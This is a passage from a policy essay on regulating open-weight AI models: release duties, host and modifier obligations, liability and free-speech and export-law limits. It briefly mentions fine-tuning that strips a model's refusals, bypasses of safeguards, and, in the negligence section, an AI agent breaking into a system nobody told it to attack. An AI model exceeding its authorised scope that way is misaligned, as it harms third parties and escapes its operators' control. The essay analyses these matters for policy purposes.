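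The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would let evaluators test models even before a company uses them internally. This early access suits open-weight models because evaluators could find faults before the weights are published. But most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Raschka estimates that open models trail closed ones by about three months, so open models as capable as today's best closed ones could be public more than a year before the measures start.

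The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". On a narrow reading, unpublished weights pose no immediate danger, but once they are public, an order to stop their release would come too late. The text should say that imminent publication can count as an immediate danger. The Secretary would also need to know about planned releases, so a duty to give notice should start on the same day as the emergency power.

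Some other proposals would implicitly restrict open weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would ban open-weight releases of covered models unless legislators limit the duty to systems the developer controls, as California's legislators did with their shutdown clause. A Senate draft from September combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas the three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

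### Anthropic's proposal and its critics

In July 2026, some US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies signed the industry letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

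Amodei asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release. Quartz (2026) reports that the testing would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. Amodei said the testing was meant to find out how risky open models are, without assuming that they must be restricted.

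The technology writer Mike Masnick regarded this as in effect a ban. The headline of his article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) adds that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Masnick compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet came to run on. He argues that if developers build the next generation of software on Kimi or Qwen, those Chinese models will become its infrastructure, and that American restrictions would make this certain.

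Whether mandatory testing amounts to a ban depends on what happens after a bad result. Suppose a model can help with serious cyberattacks once someone removes its refusals. The developer of a hosted version could log requests, check customers and persuade the regulator that the service is acceptable. An open-weight developer cannot rely on those measures, so the regulator could approve a hosted service but reject the release of the same weights. Masnick would then be right that the test bans publication for models above the danger threshold. Developers could still publish models below it after paying for the test. But if the threshold stays fixed while models improve, the best open models will eventually exceed it.

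Other critics have focused on Anthropic's motives. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Trump administration adviser David Sacks and others say such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if rivals could not publish theirs. Mishcon de Reya thinks capability thresholds with an exemption for small developers are the right structure, but does not want AI laboratories to set the thresholds alone. The exemption should also depend on the model's capability, since a test of company size alone would exempt the thirty-person firm.

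Anthropic has also faced the opposite criticism. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now.

### When a government should block a release

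Buytaert once wanted a regulator for software modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. He changed his mind because the agency approves a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to assess one by one. He now prefers the way governments regulate cars, where manufacturers certify that they have met safety standards. He would allow a release to be blocked only in exceptional cases, when rules on products and their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

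Even then, a government would have to pass his two-part test by showing clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Buytaert defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or comparable damage to society, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. The first part of the test compares the release with closed models as well as public ones, which sets the bar too high for the same reason it does in a marginal-risk test.

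The second part prevents pointless restrictions, such as blocking a domestic model when an equally dangerous foreign one is already public. It is less clear whether blocking the domestic model is pointless if the foreign one is still three months from release. Three months could help companies repair software, but would do little against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for.

The demand for clear evidence is harder to reconcile with the earlier example, in which a 10% chance of harm was enough to make an irrevocable release unwise. Under Buytaert's test, a government with evidence of only a 10% chance of harm could not block that release. His standard protects developers from officials who imagine disasters, and a permanent ban should need strong evidence. An unnecessary delay of a few months does much less harm than an unnecessary ban, so weaker evidence should be enough to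 require a hosted trial or a short wait. The developer could publish the model at the end of that period unless the government had found the evidence that a ban requires.

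## Duties after release and duties on others

A developer cannot control other people's copies of a model, but it can keep records, collect reports and pass on warnings. Hosts, modifiers and firms that run models for customers have some control over the copies they handle, so a law can give them duties too. These duties are least effective against a malicious user who downloads a model and runs it on a private machine, where nobody else can see what happens.

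### One model from release to misuse

Suppose a developer tests a covered model, judges the risk acceptable and publishes the weights in January. The table covers the period from release until someone uses the model to attack a hospital.

| Event | Who knows what | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| January: the developer publishes the weights | The developer has the test results | The developer, until it publishes |
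| March: a modifier trains the model on hacking material, removes its refusals and uploads it | The modifier knows what changed; the host sees a new file and its description | The modifier can keep the new version private; the host can refuse it |
| April: another user compresses this version and posts it on a second host | The developer and the first host may know nothing | The second host |
| June: a firm runs the compressed version for paying customers | The firm sees accounts, payments and requests | The firm can refuse requests and close accounts |
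| July: an attacker runs a copy privately | Only the attacker | Nobody who supplied the model |
| August: the attacker breaks into a hospital's network | The hospital sees the intrusion but perhaps not the model | The hospital and the police; others can warn possible victims |

Slater complains that policy proposals too often assume that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens afterwards. Here, no single company knows enough to explain the attack. Meyers and colleagues would make every actor in the chain responsible for ensuring that the others have the information they need to comply with the law and resolve incidents. The AI Act falls short of this because it does not require developers of models without systemic risk and the firms that build on them to share information about serious incidents with each other. Meyers and colleagues recommend a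 common system for sharing this information, with standard forms and protection for trade secrets.

With such a system, the hospital could report a file it found, and a host could recognise the file and tell the developer. But the hospital first has to know whom to tell. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends requiring "responsibility maps" and redress mechanisms for open systems meant to serve the public. A map attached to every covered model would help the hospital, although it would not reveal anything about the attacker's private use in July.

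### The November 2026 risk framework

The voluntary *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, divides the work similarly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They went through an earlier framework for advanced models, marked the steps that assume the developer keeps control, and proposed replacements.

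The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights, should restrict or stage access to a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. Under the framework, if a published model later turns out to be red, mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses". Checking users and monitoring what they do then falls mainly to hosts and the firms that deploy models.

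In place of direct monitoring, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers watch for abuse of comparable hosted models, examine modified versions on public sites and share early warnings. They acknowledge that these measures do not reveal private use. Abuse of hosted models is also a poor guide to abuse of downloaded ones, because careful attackers have good reason to avoid services that keep logs.

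Tse and colleagues want modifiers, hosts and deployers to have governance processes, but leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. Z.ai has a commercial interest in sharing responsibility with others, but the framework would still be stricter on open-weight developers than on closed ones, because it would count an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability. Legislators would have to decide who must act and who is liable if nobody does.

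### Records, warnings and the next release

For the original developer, a statute could contain this duty:

> After irrevocably releasing a covered model, the developer must keep its test records, publish a fingerprint of each file, run a channel for reports, and tell the regulator, known hosts and users about any serious dangers it learns of.

A developer's records let others check its assumptions when attackers get better tools. Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers keep descriptions of a model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after placing the model on the market, and information on serious incidents for at least five years. A start-up may not survive that long, so the law could require developers to deposit a copy of these records with the regulator.

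A file fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes it. The hospital's investigators could use the fingerprint to check whether a recovered file is the developer's original. But the compressed copy in the example would not match, so fingerprints cannot reliably track modified versions.

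A reporting channel is useful only if people know about it and feel safe using it. Under the Code, developers should tell modifiers, users and others about their reporting channels, and look for incidents in police reports, news reports and incident databases. They may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. They also may not delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases. A statute could protect anyone who reports a danger in good faith, since the person who discovers it may be a hospital technician with no connection to the developer.

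A public warning that describes an attack too early helps attackers. If a developer learns that its model can exploit a flaw in hospital software, it should therefore first tell the software's maker and the regulator, and warn the public in detail once a fix is available. A host with registered accounts can forward the warning to those who downloaded the model.

What a developer learns after one release should affect the next. The Code requires developers to record, before release, the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and to update the assessment if one of those conditions occurs. Thinking Machines Lab, which has published two open-weight models, describes its policy in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) as repeatedly choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". A statute could require a developer to explain, before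 its next release, how it has dealt with serious incidents involving the last one.

None of this would have stopped the attacker in July. But a warning could still help other hospitals fix the same vulnerability, and after a bad incident the developer could decide to keep its next, more capable model on its own servers.

### What model cards leave out

Warnings and records should travel with a model, and the obvious place for them is the model card, the description that accompanies a model on a host's site. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They argue that cards, use policies and licences need to work together. Nearly all the models had a card, but far fewer set limits on use:

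| Document | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

Popular models were documented no more thoroughly than others, so user demand does not appear to produce better model cards. The safety figures may be too high, because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords. Their list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praised a model's coding capabilities would count as mentioning those dangers.

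One proposal is a standard "safety card" that would cover the model's origins, including any other model whose outputs helped to train it, and how the developer taught the model to refuse requests. Its longest section would be a checklist of how the model behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. Developers would also report what nobody tested and whom to contact about safety. Anyone who modifies the model would have to update or replace the card, because the original test results apply only to the original files.

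In the running example, the modifier's card would list the January model and the training on hacking material, so the second host could see that the January safety results no longer applied. The template is weaker when the modifier is dishonest or someone reposts the file without the card. Chae and colleagues suggest cryptographic signatures and machine-readable records that pass automatically from one version to the next. These would reveal a missing or altered card, but they could not stop a modifier from lying in a new one.

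The template also has fields for the effort needed to bypass a model's safeguards and the method used. Knowing the effort helps a host decide how much care a model needs. An attacker could use the method as instructions, so under a legal version of the template, only the regulator should receive it.

Use policies may also be legally weak. Chae and colleagues argue that permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 grant rights too broad to fit with a separate list of forbidden uses, and that courts may not enforce a policy that users never accepted. They propose a revised Apache licence that includes the policy. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) similarly allow an open-source licence to include proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. But licence terms will not deter an attacker who is willing to break into a hospital.

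### Duties for hosts

Meyers and colleagues point out that the AI Act barely addresses hosts. Its category of "distributor" mainly concerns AI systems, whereas hosts usually supply models. Treating a host as the model's provider would make little sense, because a site that only stores files could not perform many of a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the provider is the developer, not the host.

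How much a host should do depends on its role. Meyers and colleagues think it would be strange to regulate a pure repository such as Hugging Face in the same way as a commercial platform that selects and supervises the models it offers. Amazon and Microsoft supported the paper and run such commercial platforms, so the distinction does not obviously favour them.

The least intrusive duty is to act on notice:

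> A host that receives a regulator's order about a dangerous model must stop distributing the model within two working days, tell the uploader why, and look for other copies on its service.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to let people report illegal content and to decide what to do about each report. But a model can be dangerous without being illegal, so this duty needs a separate rule on which models a regulator may order hosts to remove. Private complaints should lead to a review rather than automatic removal. Otherwise, competitors could use false complaints to take down a rival's model, and cautious hosts might delete tools that security researchers need.

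Searching for other copies matters because users often repackage models without safeguards, as 10a Labs found. A host can find exact copies by their fingerprints, but to find altered copies it needs labels naming the model each version came from. Tse and colleagues describe watermarks that survive some changes and techniques that infer from a version's weights which model it came from, but a determined modifier can defeat both. The Digital Services Act forbids general obligations on hosts to monitor everything they store, so a duty to block particular known files is easier to reconcile with it than a duty to inspect every upload for danger.

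Hosts should label modified versions when people upload them. The label needs to give only the source model, the kind of change and whether the original safety tests still apply. A hobbyist could provide this in a minute. Labels help honest users most, such as a company that would otherwise install a model without noticing that someone had removed its refusals.

For the most capable models, a host could also verify who downloads the weights and keep the records for a limited time. Under the Commission's guidelines, collecting personal data counts against the AI Act's open-source exemption unless the host or developer uses it only for security. This limit is sensible because the records could otherwise become a marketing database or a way to monitor researchers.

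In the example, an order in May could have removed both public copies before the attacker looked for one in July, but an order in August would have been too late. An attacker can also use a false identity, get the file from a friend or find a foreign host that ignores the order. These duties reduce the number of people who can easily get a dangerous version, but they do not affect a copy that an attacker already has.

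### Duties for modifiers and the EU's one-third rule

Only the person who modified the model in March knows exactly what the new training contained, so that person should answer for the change. Under the European Commission's indicative test, however, a modifier becomes the provider of the new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

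A modification would have to be exceptionally large to cross the threshold. Suppose the January model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. If a modifier retrains all the weights, each token takes as much computation as it did in the original training, so crossing the threshold would take more than 5.2 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, about 17,000 times fewer, to fine-tune their filtered models on biological threats.

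Four people could also modify a model one after another, each adding a tenth of the original training computation. The final model would have had 40% more training than the original, but none of the four would be a provider under the test.

The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally, and it describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A modifier who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models because, according to the Commission, the original developer could not reasonably foresee how so large a change would affect the risk. That is a good reason, but it applies just as well to a small amount of training on unusual and dangerous material.

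A better rule would look at what the modifier changed:

Anyone who publishes a modified version of a covered model must identify the model it is based on and describe the changes. If the changes could foreseeably add a listed dangerous capability, that person takes on the developer's duties for those changes.

People who make harmless changes would then only have to add a label. The person who made the March modification would have to test the effect of the hacking material, and could not publish the modified model if it failed the test.

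The rule is harder to enforce against anonymous modifiers. A host can refuse an unlabeled upload, but it cannot tell whether the uploader is lying about the training data. The rule also doesn't cover an attacker who modifies a model privately and publishes nothing. Extending it to private changes would require the state to supervise what people do on their own computers, and attackers would be the least likely to comply.

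### Firms that run models for customers

The firm in June has much the same powers as the developer of a hosted model, whether it runs an original model or a modified one. Ordinary duties to monitor and refuse therefore work without special wording for open weights.

Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that firms providing access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders", an economist's term for those who can prevent a harm most cheaply. Stout's main example is distillation, where the firm running a model can see how people create accounts, pay and send requests long before a regulator can. The same information could reveal a customer who repeatedly asks how to break into hospital networks.

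Monitoring can still miss a great deal. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a leading developer can overlook use on that scale for a time, a small firm running someone else's model may do worse. Some developers publish safety classifiers, and using these to screen requests would cost such firms less than building their own.

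The law also needs to define what counts as running a model. A company that uses a model to answer customers' requests can read those requests. A cloud provider that only rents out computers may know who is paying but not which model the customer has installed. Requiring it to look inside every rented machine would expose the data of hospitals and banks that chose open models for privacy. The law could reasonably require the cloud provider to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power and to act on a court order.

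Under EU law, a company that builds on another developer's model can have more than a deployer's duties. According to the Commission's guidelines, if a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. The company is then responsible for training it did not carry out, which gives it a strong reason to demand good documentation or choose another model.

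Monitoring by firms would have caught the attacker only if the attacker had used the June service. Monitoring may push some criminals towards private copies, but it still has some value because those copies require more skill and hardware. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run.

### Negligence

If an attack harms the hospital despite all these duties, the attacker is clearly liable, but the hospital may never find the attacker or recover any money. It may therefore sue the developer, the modifier or a host for negligence. It must generally show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage.

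US courts sometimes judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a $50,000 test would have reduced the chance of a $200 million loss by 0.1 percentage points, its expected benefit was $200,000, so skipping it was unreasonable. In practice nobody knows the probability this precisely, but the comparison shows why negligence suits duties that apply before release, when the developer can still take the precaution.

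Causation is much harder to prove. The hospital would have to show which model the attacker used, and the best evidence of that is on the attacker's machine. It would also have to show that the attack would have failed, or done less damage, without that model. A court may also decide that the attacker's crime or the modifier's retraining broke the causal link between the release and the harm, though that argument is weaker if the developer predicted this kind of misuse in its own tests.

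Such tests can therefore become evidence against the company that ran them. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues instead that thorough documentation protects responsible developers, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Each argument holds in some cases, because records help a developer in court if they show good tests and sensible decisions but hurt it if they show that it ignored a danger. Mandatory testing reduces the problem because a developer cannot protect itself by choosing not to test.

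Ramakrishnan also argues that if a model itself acts in a way closely analogous to a crime, a court should let the victim's claim reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help people harmed by an AI agent that breaks into a system nobody told it to attack. It would help the hospital less, because the attacker chose the target and the crime was clearly the attacker's.

California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont have sought to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification by others, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which warns that such reforms could discourage open development. The concern is reasonable because an open-weight developer could face claims over the same files for years, while a developer that hosts its model can limit its losses after a first incident by changing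 the service. A fair rule would make open-weight developers liable for careless testing or a failure to warn, but not for failing to control copies they could no longer reach.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, claimants must prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but they do not have to prove carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume some facts when proof would be excessively difficult.

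The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects, but the volunteer who wrote the software cannot. This exemption is narrower than one based on the licence alone, because a company that publishes weights to attract business may still be acting commercially.

The Directive also handles modification more sensibly than the one-third test. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it is treated as its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and also affects its hazards or increases its risk. The March modifier could meet this test after very little computation,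 provided they supplied the model commercially.

A manufacturer can be liable for not providing a safety update while updates are within its control. But the Directive's preamble says this liability should not apply when the owner fails to install an update the manufacturer supplied. An open-weight developer could therefore comply by publishing a corrected version, even though it cannot make anyone use it. Few existing legal texts allow for this loss of control.

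The hospital would probably gain little from the Directive. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient injured when the network failed could claim, but would have to persuade a court that a model is defective because a stranger can use it to cause harm. It is also unclear whether a file of weights alone counts as software. National negligence law still applies to the hospital's own losses. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based AI claims easier but withdrew it in 2025.

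### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. Public Knowledge (2024), a US advocacy group, raised the idea of one for open models based on certification and testing. R Street Institute's *R Street report calls for federal guidelines, liability shield* describes a tiered version that gives broader protection to lower-risk models, such as those for education. That would reassure small developers, but it would mostly protect models that are unlikely to cause a large claim.

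LawAI warns that insurance premiums would no longer accurately reflect risk if safe harbours shielded companies from paying for harm. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage and another has a 0.01% chance. An insurer would have to charge at least $10 million to cover the first and $100,000 to cover the second. If the law protects both developers completely, both premiums fall to zero, and the developer of the riskier model no longer pays more. LawAI instead wants clear liability rules, especially for harm to people who never used the product, such as the hospital's patients.

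A presumption would preserve more of this incentive than complete immunity:

> A court must presume that a developer took reasonable care if it passed the required tests, reported them accurately and has performed its duties since release. The claimant may rebut this presumption by showing that the developer knew of the danger or should have discovered it.

Because the protection depends on the developer meeting its duties since release, a developer that discovers a danger in July has a reason to disclose it. If it hid the danger, it would lose the protection. This condition also answers part of Ramakrishnan's concern, since a developer that tests thoroughly and reports what it finds would be safer in court than one that avoids doing so.

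Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes a different kind of safe harbour, which would protect AI companies from antitrust law rather than from claims by victims. The leading laboratories want to cooperate against security threats and the distillation of their models without being accused of collusion. In return for this protection, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

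This proposal would give closed developers a reason to publish models and pay for outside testing. It would also put pressure on the evaluators, since a failed test would delay a release promised to the public. The hospital could still sue, because an antitrust exemption does not affect a negligence claim. But the proposal leaves open who should pay if the evaluators approve a model and an attacker then misuses it.

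A liability shield for careful developers would make that question more pressing. If the developer took reasonable care and nobody can find the attacker, the hospital and its patients bear the loss. A fund financed by developers of covered models could compensate them without proof that anyone was careless. Contributions would have to rise with the risk of each release, or careful developers would pay for reckless ones. Victims would still need evidence that a covered model contributed to the harm, and in a private attack they may not be able to find any.

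## Free speech, export law and releases from abroad

Even a better-worded release duty would face obstacles. In the United States, publishing weights may be protected speech, and export law mostly exempts published information. The leading open-weight model comes from China, where American and European regulators have only indirect influence.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and publication from government interference. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that block publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If weights are protected speech, a law that makes developers wait for permission to release them is a prior restraint.

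The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission for both his source code and the paper describing it. A district court held that both were speech, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in Lawfare, a site on law and national security. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed about the source code and objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

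Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and law. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code without a licence, but would need one to export the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. It indicated that the test was intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden speech much more than necessary.

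Neither case settles the status of weights. A programmer can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Rozenshtein therefore regards weights as instructions to a machine, not as expression. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Another essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech". If so, restrictions would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it.

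Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disputes the claim that a model's outputs are human speech. ChatGPT may call Paul the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees, so its answer does not communicate any person's opinion. However, the essay accepts that model weights may have some First Amendment protection.

Researchers study weights and publish altered versions to demonstrate their findings, which weakens the comparison with unreadable machine code. But winning that point might not help a developer much. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech, yet upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could treat weights the same way and ask mainly why the law restricts them.

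### What courts would require of a licensing scheme

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections. This is prudent because a regime without them could fail entirely if courts decide that weights are speech, and developers could then publish dangerous models while Congress wrote a replacement. The protections will have added little burden if courts decide otherwise.

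The basic requirements come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Supreme Court held that a censor may delay a film only briefly before a court reviews the matter, that the court must decide promptly, and that the censor must start the case and prove it. Other decisions require narrow, objective standards, so that officials cannot refuse a permit merely because they dislike the applicant. A release duty could meet these requirements as follows:

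> A developer may irrevocably release a covered model 30 days after filing its test results, unless the regulator has asked a court to forbid the release. The court must decide within another 30 days. It may forbid the release only if the regulator proves that the model has a listed dangerous capability.

An approval duty that lets a regulator block publication by not answering would fail this test. But a 30-day deadline would leave a regulator that repeated the developer's tests almost no time to prepare a case, since the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days (four weeks) as a suitable minimum for most evaluations of systemic risk. The regulator would need access to the model before the 30 days began.

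The burden of proof is another difficulty. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. A judge who follows that approach is unlikely to permanently ban a release over a 10% chance of harm, but the government could much more easily defend a delay of some weeks for testing.

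Free-speech law also limits how much a legislature can rely on open norms. Terms such as "unacceptable risk" stay useful as technology changes, but they give officials the kind of discretion that troubled the judges in Bernstein's case. The statute could keep its general wording if the regulator had to publish which capabilities it will test and the passing scores before any developer filed its results.

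Duties that do not block publication raise fewer problems, but still raise some. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that state laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may also violate the First Amendment, and describe California as an early test case. A duty to file test scores with a regulator should be easier to defend than a duty to publish the company's opinion about catastrophic risk, because courts are usually more willing to let the government compel statements of fact than statements of opinion.

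### Whether functional wording is safer

A statute that names open weights restricts one way of publishing a model but leaves the same model unrestricted behind an API, so a developer could argue that legislators had singled out a disfavoured group of publishers. Legislators could answer this argument by basing the duty on irrevocable release, because a developer cannot correct a mistake after such a release.

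Functional wording could also reduce the procedural burden. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit scheme for park events did not need all of the *Freedman* protections, because it applied regardless of what speakers wanted to say. The scheme still needed adequate standards and court review. A release duty might be treated the same way if it applied regardless of what a model conveyed.

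Some tests of a model's danger make it harder to show that the law regulates the model's function rather than the information it provides. A cybersecurity test can measure whether a model breaks into a network, which is clearly a function. But a biology test often measures whether a model can explain how to make something, so a court might conclude that the government objects to the information. Drafters could reduce this risk by testing whether the model helps people complete a task, but some of that help will always consist of explanations.

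Excluding training recipes from the definition of release also limits the free-speech objection. Recipes consist largely of source code and scientific papers, the material that Bernstein wanted to publish. If training later became cheap enough for the definition to cover recipes, the objection would become much stronger.

A law that names its target can still survive a free speech challenge. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a 2024 law that named TikTok and required its Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data. Functional wording therefore improves a release law's chances but doesn't guarantee that courts will uphold it. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*,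 concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

### The export exemption for published information

Export law is a possible alternative because it already requires companies to get licences before they send sensitive technology abroad. The US Commerce Department administers the main rules for civilian technology with military uses. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export.

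But the rules do not cover software that a company has made widely available. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, this exception and a similar one for "informational materials" in US sanctions law reflect First Amendment values. Oddly, a developer may therefore need a licence to send controlled weights privately to one laboratory in Beijing, but not to post them for the whole world, including that laboratory.

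The encryption dispute ended in a similar way. From 2000 the government let people publish encryption source code online without a licence if they emailed officials a copy or the web address, in effect replacing a licensing duty with a duty to give notice.

The first US export rule on AI weights, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, restricted exports of weights for models above a training-compute threshold but kept the exemption for open-weight models. Officials reasoned that the benefits of publishing such models without a licence outweighed the risks at the time. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could export the covered weights to the most restricted group of countries. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in favoured countries could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards. In May 2025, the Trump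 administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

The underlying statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also discourages controls that would achieve little. Before controlling an emerging technology, officials must consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect American development, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that many controls on AI software would be ineffective by these criteria, which is why agencies have imposed so few. The case for controlling American open-weight models is especially weak while Chinese ones lead.

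### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department took a new approach on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic in a letter that the company needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Another company had reported that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and reach their cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both hosted models for everyone.

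Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the government had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5.

The seriousness of the danger remains disputed. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a former White House adviser said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

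The order's legal basis is doubtful because a person who uses a hosted model never receives the weights. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software falls outside export control. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if the Commerce Department already had that power. Harvard Law Review notes that export rules do not treat giving ready-to-run software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though the recipient might laboriously reconstruct its source code. This weakens an argument the department could make, that users can extract a hosted model's abilities through distillation. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

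Anthropic could disable the models within hours of the order only because it had never published their weights.

Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. That is the government's best argument for controlling them while a developer keeps them private. Published information is exempt, however, so posting the weights for everyone may remove them from export control altogether. Congress could suspend the exemption until a covered model had passed a test, but that would be a licensing scheme for publication, with all the free-speech problems described above.

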